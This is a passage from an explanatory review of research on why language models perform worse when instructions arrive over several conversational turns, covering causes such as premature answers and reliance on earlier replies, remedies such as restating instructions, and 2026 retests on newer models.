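The way conversations end could also create part of the pattern. A conversation stops once the model answers correctly, so a correct first attempt would always come at the very end and land in the last group. Suppose a model first attempts Jay's snowball problem in the second of five possible turns. If it is right, that turn is the end of the conversation, but if it is wrong and never recovers, the conversation lasts five turns and the same attempt came 40% of the way through. The paper describes the groups in terms of "turns of the conversation", which suggests the researchers counted this way. If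 they counted against the number of shards instead, this problem would not arise.

The table also seems inconsistent with the main results. R1 averaged about 69 on code and math in conversation, and Gemini about 66, but every figure in each model's row is lower than its average. An overall average can't be higher than the average of every group, so the researchers must have selected or weighted the conversations differently for this table.

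The scoring rule favors early answers because a model that starts early gets more attempts and keeps its best score. Models still scored lower in conversations where they answered early.

A fairer test would keep the problem the same and change only the timing. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,035 medical cases, each split into pieces. In one version, the model received the diagnostic question first and could answer at any point, then change its answer later. In the other, it received the same pieces in the same order, but the question came only at the end. The table shows results for four of the 11 models on the largest set of cases.

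| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5 | 76.5 | 94.8 | 95.0 |
| o4-mini | 95.3 | 76.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0 | 61.4 | 88.8 | 86.0 |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3 | 38.5 | 68.3 | 79.0 |

The models' first answers were much worse than their answers to the whole case, despite instructions to wait until they had enough information. But the first three models, including o4-mini (a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI released alongside o3), recovered almost completely by the end. Only Med42, an older medical model, finished well below the score it got when the question came last.

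Answering early therefore doesn't have to ruin the final answer. But these questions were multiple choice, so changing an answer meant little more than picking a different option. A wrong program or database query leaves much more text for the model to build on, which may be why recovery looks harder in the main study.

*Found in Conversation* provides evidence from a math task in the main study. In the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B to wait or ask for missing facts, and then to answer once it had them all. This raised its score in conversation from 44.7 to 55.6. The model scored 71.5 when it received the same facts in a list, so this training closed about 40% of the gap. Early answers could account for more of the gap than that, because the trained model sometimes waited too long, or for less, because this stage also trained it on correct final answers.

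Answering early can also leave a model without enough information when it has to collect the facts itself. When Huang and colleagues blocked premature answers on logic problems with three missing facts, two Qwen models collected enough information more often, by 10 and 26 percentage points. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant change. This effect can't explain much of the drop in the main study, because the user there supplies the remaining facts until the model gets the answer right.

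### Building on wrong answers

If models revise old answers instead of starting again, their answers should get longer as leftover material accumulates. Laban and colleagues measured answer length on code, database queries, captions and summaries, excluding the surrounding text. The last attempts in a conversation were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, which they call "answer bloat". On code, queries and summaries, first attempts were about the normal length and later ones grew longer.

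Some of this growth is probably due to the problems that reach later attempts, which have more requirements and need longer answers anyway. In code and database conversations, a model makes an eighth attempt only if the first seven failed and the problem has at least eight shards.

Comparing only correct answers removes part of this bias. Correct programs were 27% longer in conversation, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 when the models got complete instructions. Correct database queries were 14% longer in conversation. The two sets of solved problems differ, but the models probably solved fewer of the hard ones in conversation, which should have made those programs shorter. The extra length is good evidence that old material stays in the answers, but not that it causes failures, since all of these answers were correct.

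In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its final one, using the same six tasks and five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, compared with an average drop of about 19 points when models received the instructions over a conversation instead of all at once.

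That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Removing the models' earlier replies raised scores by 22.3 points on actions but lowered them by 13.3 on code, and DeepSeek V3.2 did 14.9 points worse without its replies. On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the removal turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. Earlier replies evidently contain useful work as well as mistakes, so removing them all is a poor measure of how much harm the mistakes do.

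The effect on actions is large enough to suggest that old replies are a major cause of failure on that task. Claude and Gemini did badly on it, but neither was among the five models in which the effect was measured.

In a smaller set of conversations, Li and colleagues replaced each old reply with "Acknowledged", repeated until it was as long as the original. Scores rose by 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points with the short version, so the length of the old replies was not the problem.

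The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. Of the 157 with right-or-wrong answers, 48% succeeded after at least one of these replacements. Some of those successes were probably luck, because the researchers tried replacing about six replies per conversation and repeated runs didn't always agree. In two-thirds of the conversations that improved, changing any one of several replies helped, which doesn't fit well with the idea that a conversation fails because of a single bad reply.

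Other studies also find that keeping earlier replies in the conversation can help or hurt. In one part of *Hy-MultiTurn*, models that saw only the user's messages did nearly as well as models that also saw well-written replies from GPT-5.5, which suggests that the models' own replies caused the trouble. In another part, removing the replies hurt performance because the replies had restated requirements that were easy to miss. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that removing GPT-5.4's replies helped less when the user's next message depended more on them.

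Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, argue that models stick to their earlier reasoning whether or not it is still valid, and that answering too early is only a symptom of this. Their best argument comes from a second kind of conversation, in which the user first gives a complete problem with some wrong numbers and then corrects them. A model can't avoid errors in these conversations by waiting to answer, and the models they tested still struggled to update their answers.

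They also used GPT-4o to classify failed conversations and traced 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies. That figure is probably too high. Replies written before the model has all the facts usually contain a mistake, so a classifier looking for the cause of a failure will nearly always find a mistake to blame. Li and colleagues' experiment is more convincing because they changed the replies and measured the result.

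Training results give the general idea some support. With the full method in *Found in Conversation*, Llama 3.1 8B practiced giving final answers after its own earlier replies and scored 71.7 on math. It scored only 60.0 when it practiced after prewritten replies instead. Learning to handle its own replies seems to have mattered about as much as learning to wait.

It is less clear why a model would rely on its old replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) suggests that it treats them as examples to imitate. Language models are good at continuing a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, and their own earlier replies may serve as such examples. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence comes from agents that carry out tasks over many steps, a different setting from this one.

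The problem also appears outside simulations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations. Another model classified 14% of turns as containing errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for a different method of plotting data, and the new code kept a setting that belonged to the old method. When the researchers replaced the old replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is unsurprising, because unrelated text contains no relevant mistake to carry over.

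### Neglecting the middle turns

The citations in a summary show which turns the model drew on. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, compared with about 12% per turn if they had been evenly split. Documents from the second and third turns received 8% each, and the share then rose gradually toward the end. About 5% of citations were to documents that didn't exist.

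This result is better evidence of cause than the timing result. Laban and colleagues assigned documents to turns at random, so the neglected documents were no less important on average, and their position in the conversation must have made the difference. The researchers report only an average for all 15 models, without separate results for the six compared here, but they say the effect was usually milder in stronger models.

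It is less clear that conversation causes this pattern. Models are also known to overlook material in the middle of a single long message, and the paper doesn't report comparable citation figures for the settings where all the documents arrive together. The pattern could also come from revising old summaries, since the summary covered documents from the first turn before any others arrived.

Forgetting also seems unlikely to explain much of the drop on the other tasks, which involve far less text. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them when needed, the model recovered only about 3 of the 33 points it had lost in conversation on the four right-or-wrong tasks. It apparently had the facts available but didn't use them properly.

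### Writing long replies

The reply-length analysis is better controlled than the other three in one respect, because it compares runs of the same instruction by the same model. Laban and colleagues ranked each set of ten conversations by average reply length and divided them into five groups of two. The table shows average scores for three of these groups.

| Task | Shortest replies | Middle group | Longest replies |
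|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Database | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| Actions | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Math | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
| Data-to-text | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summary | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

Longer replies were associated with lower scores on every task except actions. Differences between problems or models can't explain this association, so it is stronger evidence than the timing analysis. It fits the researchers' explanation for the reasoning models, that longer replies contain more assumptions.

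But failure could also cause the longer answers. Answers get longer as a conversation goes on, and a code or database conversation ends early if the model succeeds. Failing conversations continue, which raises their average answer length.

Caption and summary tasks don't normally end early, but their scoring penalizes length more directly. Longer summaries lost more of their content to the 300-word limit, and BLEU lowers a caption's score for extra words that aren't in the reference captions. These rules could cause at least part of the decline even if long replies never confused a model.

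The exception fits the way the actions task works, since a very short reply may contain only the newest of the required commands.

### Misreading what the user wants

Liu and colleagues argue instead that the models behave sensibly and the trouble comes from misunderstandings between users and models. Training rewards models for being helpful, so they answer an incomplete request provisionally, based on what a typical user would want. The user then adds another detail without objecting, and the model treats this as approval.

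The pastry conversation fits this account well. The user never says that Andrew didn't bake any croissants. A person would probably object to a list of four made-up pastries, but the simulated user seldom corrects anything, and here it moves on to the next fact.

Liu and colleagues express the idea as a formula:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum has one term for each thing the user might mean. The first factor in each term is the probability that the model gives a particular reply if it knows what the user means, and the second is the probability it assigns to that meaning, given the conversation so far. The paper argues that the first factor barely changes between settings and that models fail because of the second. A more capable model cannot recover important details that the conversation leaves out.

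By the last turn of a full-length conversation, though, the model has all the details. If it still misjudges the user's intention, the cause must be either how the information arrived or the model's own replies along the way. The second possibility is close to the explanation based on old replies, so the two accounts overlap more than Liu and colleagues suggest.

They claim that bigger models and better training can't close the gap alone. As evidence, they say that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance because they all assume the same average user. In the main study, however, models kept about 60% and lost about 40%. Scout also scored more than twice as high as Claude on actions in conversation, which is hard to explain if both made the same assumptions. Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the claim, since they closed at least three-quarters of small models'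 gap on math through training alone.

Liu and colleagues raised scores by 20 points or more by rewriting the conversation as one clear request. This fits their theory, but the rewrite also removes the model's earlier replies from its input, so the result can't show which of the two explanations is right.

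## What reduces the drop: restated instructions, other settings and later models

Laban and colleagues tried several ways to prevent the drop, but none brought scores in conversation back to the level of a single complete message. They ran these tests only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the six models compared here might respond differently, especially on tasks such as actions, where their scores varied widely.

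### Restating the instructions

If a model struggles because the facts are scattered over several messages, repeating them might help. The researchers tested two ways of doing this on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

In the first, which they call "recap", the conversation runs as usual until the user has revealed every shard. If the model still hasn't answered correctly, the user sends one more message to say that its earlier solutions were wrong, list all the shards and ask it to try again. In the second, called "snowball", each message contains the new shard and all the earlier ones. In Jay's problem, the message that mentions the melting also includes the rate and the target.

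| Model | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |

Recap closed about half of the gap between sharded and full scores for GPT-4o and 44% of it for GPT-4o-mini. Snowball closed 18% of the gap for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Laban and colleagues put the benefit of snowball at 15% to 20%, which is right for GPT-4o but too low for GPT-4o-mini.

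Recap is unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because it requires knowing which message is the last. The simulation has a complete list of shards, but a chatbot can't tell whether its user has finished. The extra message also uses the answer key, since it comes only after the model has failed. Someone who doesn't know how long Jay needs can't tell the model that three hours is wrong.

An app could use snowball automatically by storing and resending the user's messages. Snowball probably helps less because the first request is still incomplete. The model can still guess, and its guesses stay in the conversation.

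The recap scores also suggest that a failed conversation makes a problem harder to solve, even after the instructions are restated. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of sharded conversations, and the final restatement raised its score by 17.5 points, which means it corrected about 43% of the failures. When GPT-4o received the same lists in a new conversation, it answered 90.9% correctly. Even if all its errors on the lists were on problems it had also failed in conversation, it would still have solved about 78% of those problems from a fresh start. For GPT-4o-mini, the restatement corrected about 32% of failures, compared with at least 69% from a fresh start.

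So the same list works much better without a failed conversation above it. But Li and colleagues gained little when they erased the old replies and left the user's facts spread over several messages. They tested mostly different models, but the two results suggest that a model needs both a new conversation and all the facts in one message.

### A hint in the system prompt

The researchers also tried a simpler approach, adding one sentence to GPT-4o's system message to say that the user might not give all the necessary information at once and that the model could ask for clarification.

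GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its code score rose from 61.3 to 68.0 and its database score from 42.3 to 45.2, while its math score barely changed and its actions score fell from 65.0 to 59.0. Differences of this size could all be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the hint had any effect.

The hint could help only a little, because the simulated user gives at most one fact per turn whatever the model asks. The hint also didn't tell the model to delay its answer or to discard an old answer when new facts arrived. Chen and colleagues' training results show that models can learn this behavior, so a more specific instruction might work better than the one tested.

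### Lowering the temperature

Since most of the loss shows up as inconsistency between runs, another idea is to remove randomness by lowering the temperature. The main experiment used a temperature of 1.0, at which a model often picks a token other than the most likely one. At 0, it always picks the most likely token, so the same input should produce nearly the same reply every time.

Laban and colleagues tried three temperatures for the model under test and for the simulated user. The table shows unreliability, the gap between good and bad runs, so lower is better.

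| Setting | GPT-4o at 1.0 | GPT-4o at 0.5 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1.0 | GPT-4o-mini at 0.5 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 6.8 |
| Concatenated | 20.2 | 17.8 | 5.8 | 20.2 | 17.8 | 9.5 |
| Sharded, user at 1.0 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 46.8 | 51.0 |
| Sharded, user at 0 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |

Setting the temperature to 0 made GPT-4o almost perfectly consistent when it had complete instructions. In conversation, its unreliability stayed at about 30 even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0, which is higher than its unreliability with complete instructions at the normal temperature.

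The reason is that small differences grow over a conversation. Even at a temperature of 0, language models aren't fully deterministic in practice, because tiny rounding differences can tip the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. This often changes only the wording of a single reply, but in a conversation each reply becomes part of the input for the next one and affects what the user says. If the model asks how fast Jay works in one run and how many snowballs he wants in another, the simulated user reveals different facts, and the two conversations soon diverge.

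Suppose each reply has a 5% chance of taking a different direction. A conversation with six replies then has a 26% chance of at least one such departure, and any later reply can build on it.

Lowering GPT-4o-mini's temperature had mixed effects on its reliability, although Laban and colleagues write that it brought no improvement. With the user's temperature at 0, the model's unreliability fell from 38.5 to 30.5, but with the user's at 0.5, it rose from 31.7 to 40.5. These opposite changes suggest that the individual values are noisy. None of them is close to the single-message figures, so the broader conclusion still holds.

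Lower unreliability would not necessarily mean better answers anyway, since a model that is always wrong is also perfectly consistent.

### Starting a new chat

The researchers advise ordinary users to stop arguing with a model that has lost track and open a new conversation. They recommend gathering all the requirements into one message first. The user can ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into the new chat.

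The concatenated setting, which puts the facts in one list, closely resembles this remedy and was tested on all six models. On the actions task, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 33.3 to 96.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 36.3 to 98.1. No other remedy in the paper produced a gain nearly as large.

The concatenated setting doesn't test how well a model consolidates requirements, because the researchers wrote and checked the lists. In real use, the summary would come from the model that had just gone wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, which invented four pastries for Andrew, might well have included them in its list of requirements. A user should therefore check that the summary contains only what they said. Liu and colleagues' success with automatic rewriting suggests that a model can often consolidate requirements well, but they used a separate step designed for it.

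Laban and colleagues also suggest trying again with the same information. This could help if failures are partly due to chance, as the large gap between good and bad runs implies. It helps most when the user can recognize a good answer. A programmer can run the code, but someone with two different answers to Jay's problem still has to work out which is right. Retrying doesn't address the cause if the user again reveals the facts one at a time.

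Li and colleagues' code results showed that a completely fresh start can throw away useful work, so it may be worth carrying over any working code along with the list of requirements.

Laban and colleagues expect the drop mainly in tasks where the model has to produce something new, the request has at least three separate requirements, and each new requirement changes the whole answer. Translating a document a few sentences at a time or asking a series of unrelated questions doesn't fit that description.

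Some users had reached the same conclusion on their own. The paper cites a Reddit discussion in which users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, recommend starting new chats as often as possible. This evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from people working on real code instead of simulated tasks.

### Condensing the conversation automatically

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shortens the chat history in the background while the conversation continues. One part, the Condenser, is a language model that follows a few worked examples to compress earlier turns. A smaller part, the Decider, helps select what to keep. The chatbot needs no retraining, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

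The system cut the number of tokens in the history by up to 72% in ten-turn conversations. Singh and colleagues tested it with 13 models on several sets of multi-turn problems and found that it narrowed the gap between single-message and multi-turn performance. Accuracy rose on some sets and stayed about the same on others. The system also handled irrelevant turns well.

The 72% measures the reduction in the history's length, not a gain in accuracy. A shorter history makes replies faster and cheaper, but it is less clear that it would solve the problem in the Laban study, where most conversations were already short. Length made almost no difference in Li and colleagues' test, so any gain in accuracy probably comes from what the system removes and how it restates the rest. A person checking a list before starting a new chat could catch a model's wrong assumption, but an automatic system might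 preserve it as fact.

### The February 2026 retest

Newer models still do worse in multi-turn conversations, but the drop is somewhat smaller. In February 2026, Laban's team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder reported that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The improvement was largest on Python tasks, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. The Decoder's headline says that models lose "up to 33%", but 33% appears to be the average, like the earlier 39%, so some models probably lost more. The article gives no scores for individual models.

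The improvement may be smaller than six percentage points. The 39% drop compares conversation with the original complete instruction, but The Decoder describes the retest as comparing the sharded setting with the concatenated one. On that comparison, the 15 models in the original study lost about 36%, based on the paper's table of scores, so the drop would have shrunk by only three points.

The original 15 models included several small, weak ones, so the six compared here are a closer match for a group of leading models from GPT-5 onward. These six lost 35% on average against the concatenated setting. A change from 35% to 33% could easily come from chance or from the team's choice of models.

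The Python result is also a smaller change than it seems. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 14% on code relative to the concatenated setting, and GPT-4.1 lost only 18%. Both losses were already within the range reported for some of the newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and o3 lost between 27% and 39%, so models like these may have improved more. Checking this would require scores for each new model.

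Liu and colleagues' results don't suggest a large improvement either. In their version of the experiment, GPT-5.2's performance fell by 47%, compared with about 41% for the six older models on the same four tasks. The methods differed somewhat, so GPT-5.2 isn't necessarily worse, but its performance clearly still dropped.

### Evidence from late 2026

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, asked more generally how long published claims about language models stay true. They repeated tests of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. Some of these models are much newer than any the February retest could have covered.

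For each finding, the researchers fitted a trend line to see how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then estimated how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026, and classed the finding as expired if a fifth or less was left. By this standard, 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger.

Queen and Zou list trouble with "multi-turn instructions" among the findings that weakened, which means, according to the trend, that more than a fifth of the original effect remained. The phrase could describe several different tests, so this isn't necessarily a second measurement of the 39% drop. In the February retest, roughly 85% to 90% of the original drop remained, depending on the baseline.

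Newer models have largely stopped missing facts in the middle of long texts, and they now seldom abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it. If they still have trouble following instructions given over several turns, neither problem is likely to be the main cause.

A trend across 20 models doesn't show how any one of them performs. Queen and Zou point out that a finding can count as expired while the effect remains strong in some models. Likewise, an effect that has weakened overall could have almost disappeared in the best models.

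### Users who change what they want

In the original study, the user's goal never changed. Laban told The Decoder's readers to expect steeper drops when people change their minds, and in July 2026 he, Neville and Jihoon Tack published a test of this. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* covers conversations in which the user adds a missing detail, revises an earlier one, or switches to a related task.

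The researchers built each conversation backward from an existing problem with a known answer. By the last turn, the user always wants exactly what the original problem asked for, so the original scoring method still works. To create a revision, a language model invents a false earlier value for the user to correct later. To create a switch, it invents an earlier task that shares some facts with the final one. In the problem about Jay, the user might first ask how many snowballs he will have after two hours, then ask how long he needs to make 60. Both tasks use the same rate and melting, but the two-hour limit applies only to the first.

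The main test includes two changes of each kind, six in all, spread over up to seven turns. The problems come from GSM8K, which the original study used for its math task, and from three harder collections: BIRD-SQL (database queries), BrowseComp+ (questions that require searching through documents) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software). The table shows the percentage of problems solved, first as a single complete request and then in conversation.

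| Model | Math | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 49.0 → 34.0 | 72.0 → 0.0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77.0 → 61.0 | 53.0 → 50.0 | 80.0 → 62.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80.0 → 71.0 | 65.0 → 57.0 | 86.0 → 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75.0 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 40.0 | 86.0 → 84.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 53.0 | 36.0 → 15.0 | 76.0 → 76.0 |
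| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 50.0 → 33.0 | 84.0 → 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72.0 → 66.0 | 44.0 → 30.0 | 82.0 → 70.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75.0 → 68.0 | 55.0 → 52.0 | 86.0 → 72.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61.0 → 56.0 | 17.0 → 5.0 | 56.0 → 0.0 |

Every model did worse on math, database queries and search. The math results are the most convincing because they cover 200 problems and all nine models had similar drops, between 16% and 23%. The problems are easy, and the models almost always solved them when they got the whole problem at once.

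The software results need more caution. They rest on only 50 problems, so Gemini's two-point drop is a single problem. Agents like GPT 5.1 used up the 100 tool calls (commands such as searching a file or running a test) they were allowed per turn, so the three scores of zero don't mean that those models can't program. When the researchers examined how agents used their calls, they found that fewer than 4 in 100 ran or edited code, and the rest were exploratory.

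DeepSeek V3.2's score on the software task appears not to have dropped, but the researchers allowed it and Kimi K2.6 200 calls per turn because both models kept reaching the lower limit. GPT 5.1 might have scored well above zero with 200 calls. The different limits make the comparison between models on this task unfair, though a real user would also be unhappy with an agent that never finished.

#### Adding, revising and switching

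The researchers also tested each kind of change separately on GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5. Each row below shows the results for GPT 5.5 with two changes of one kind.

| Changes during the conversation | Math | Database | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single request) | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details added | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
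| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three kinds | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Laban's expectation about people changing their minds was only partly right, because correcting a detail did little harm while changing the task caused a clear drop on math and database queries. GPT 5.1 showed the same pattern on both. Further changes after the task changed lowered performance more, perhaps because the model then had to combine earlier facts with new ones.

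Some of the other differences are probably noise. On search, GPT 5.5 scored 46 when the user only added details and 57 when the user also made four other changes. There is no obvious reason the more complicated conversation would be easier, and each score is based on 100 questions.

The row for added details is the closest to the original experiment, and it shows only a small drop on math. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 to 96.0 and GPT 5.1 from 98.0 to 97.0. The six older models had fallen from about 90 to 67 on problems from the same collection.

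Much of this apparent progress may come from the test. In the newer study, the user adds details only twice, so the first message can already contain most of the problem, while the original study split problems as finely as possible. GPT-5.2 scored 69.6 on math in Liu and colleagues' sharded conversations, but 83.0 in the newer study with six changes, including switches. The newer study also ran models at their default level of reasoning, and its user follows a template with clear signals such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may make a change easier to notice than in a real chat.

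This test is stricter than the original study in one respect, because only the last answer counts, whereas models in the original study kept the score of their best attempt.

#### Reminding newer models

The researchers tried two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on database queries. One was an instruction at every turn to carefully review the conversation before answering. The other restated everything the user currently wanted, much like snowball but without outdated details or abandoned tasks.

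Both methods helped. When the user switched tasks, the full restatement raised the score from 65 to 75, closing two-thirds of the gap to the single-request score of 80. GPT-4o had recovered less than a fifth of its gap with snowball. The tasks and models differ too much to show whether newer models make better use of reminders, but leaving out instructions that no longer apply seems sensible. That would be difficult in an ordinary app, which would first have to work out what the user still wants, while the simulation has this information from the start.

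On math problems, the researchers asked GPT 5.1 after each turn to describe the user's current request. It was right at least 96% of the time after the user added or revised details, but 89% of the time after one task switch and 82% after two. So part of the trouble with switches is that the model fails to recognize what the user now wants. GPT 5.5 still fell short when given a correct restatement, so the old conversation probably interferes in other ways too.

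#### Whether any newer model is robust

No model in the evolving-intent study kept its score on all four tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest average loss, 11% of its score, while GPT 5.5 and Kimi K2.6 each lost about 12%. These three are too close to rank, and Kimi could make more tool calls on the software task.

Robustness on a single test is more common. GPT 5.5 and GPT 5.1 were nearly robust on math when the user only added or revised details. Gemini was nearly robust on software repair but lost 16% on math and 22% on search. The study tested no OpenAI model newer than GPT 5.5, so its results don't show how the GPT-6 models OpenAI now recommends would do.
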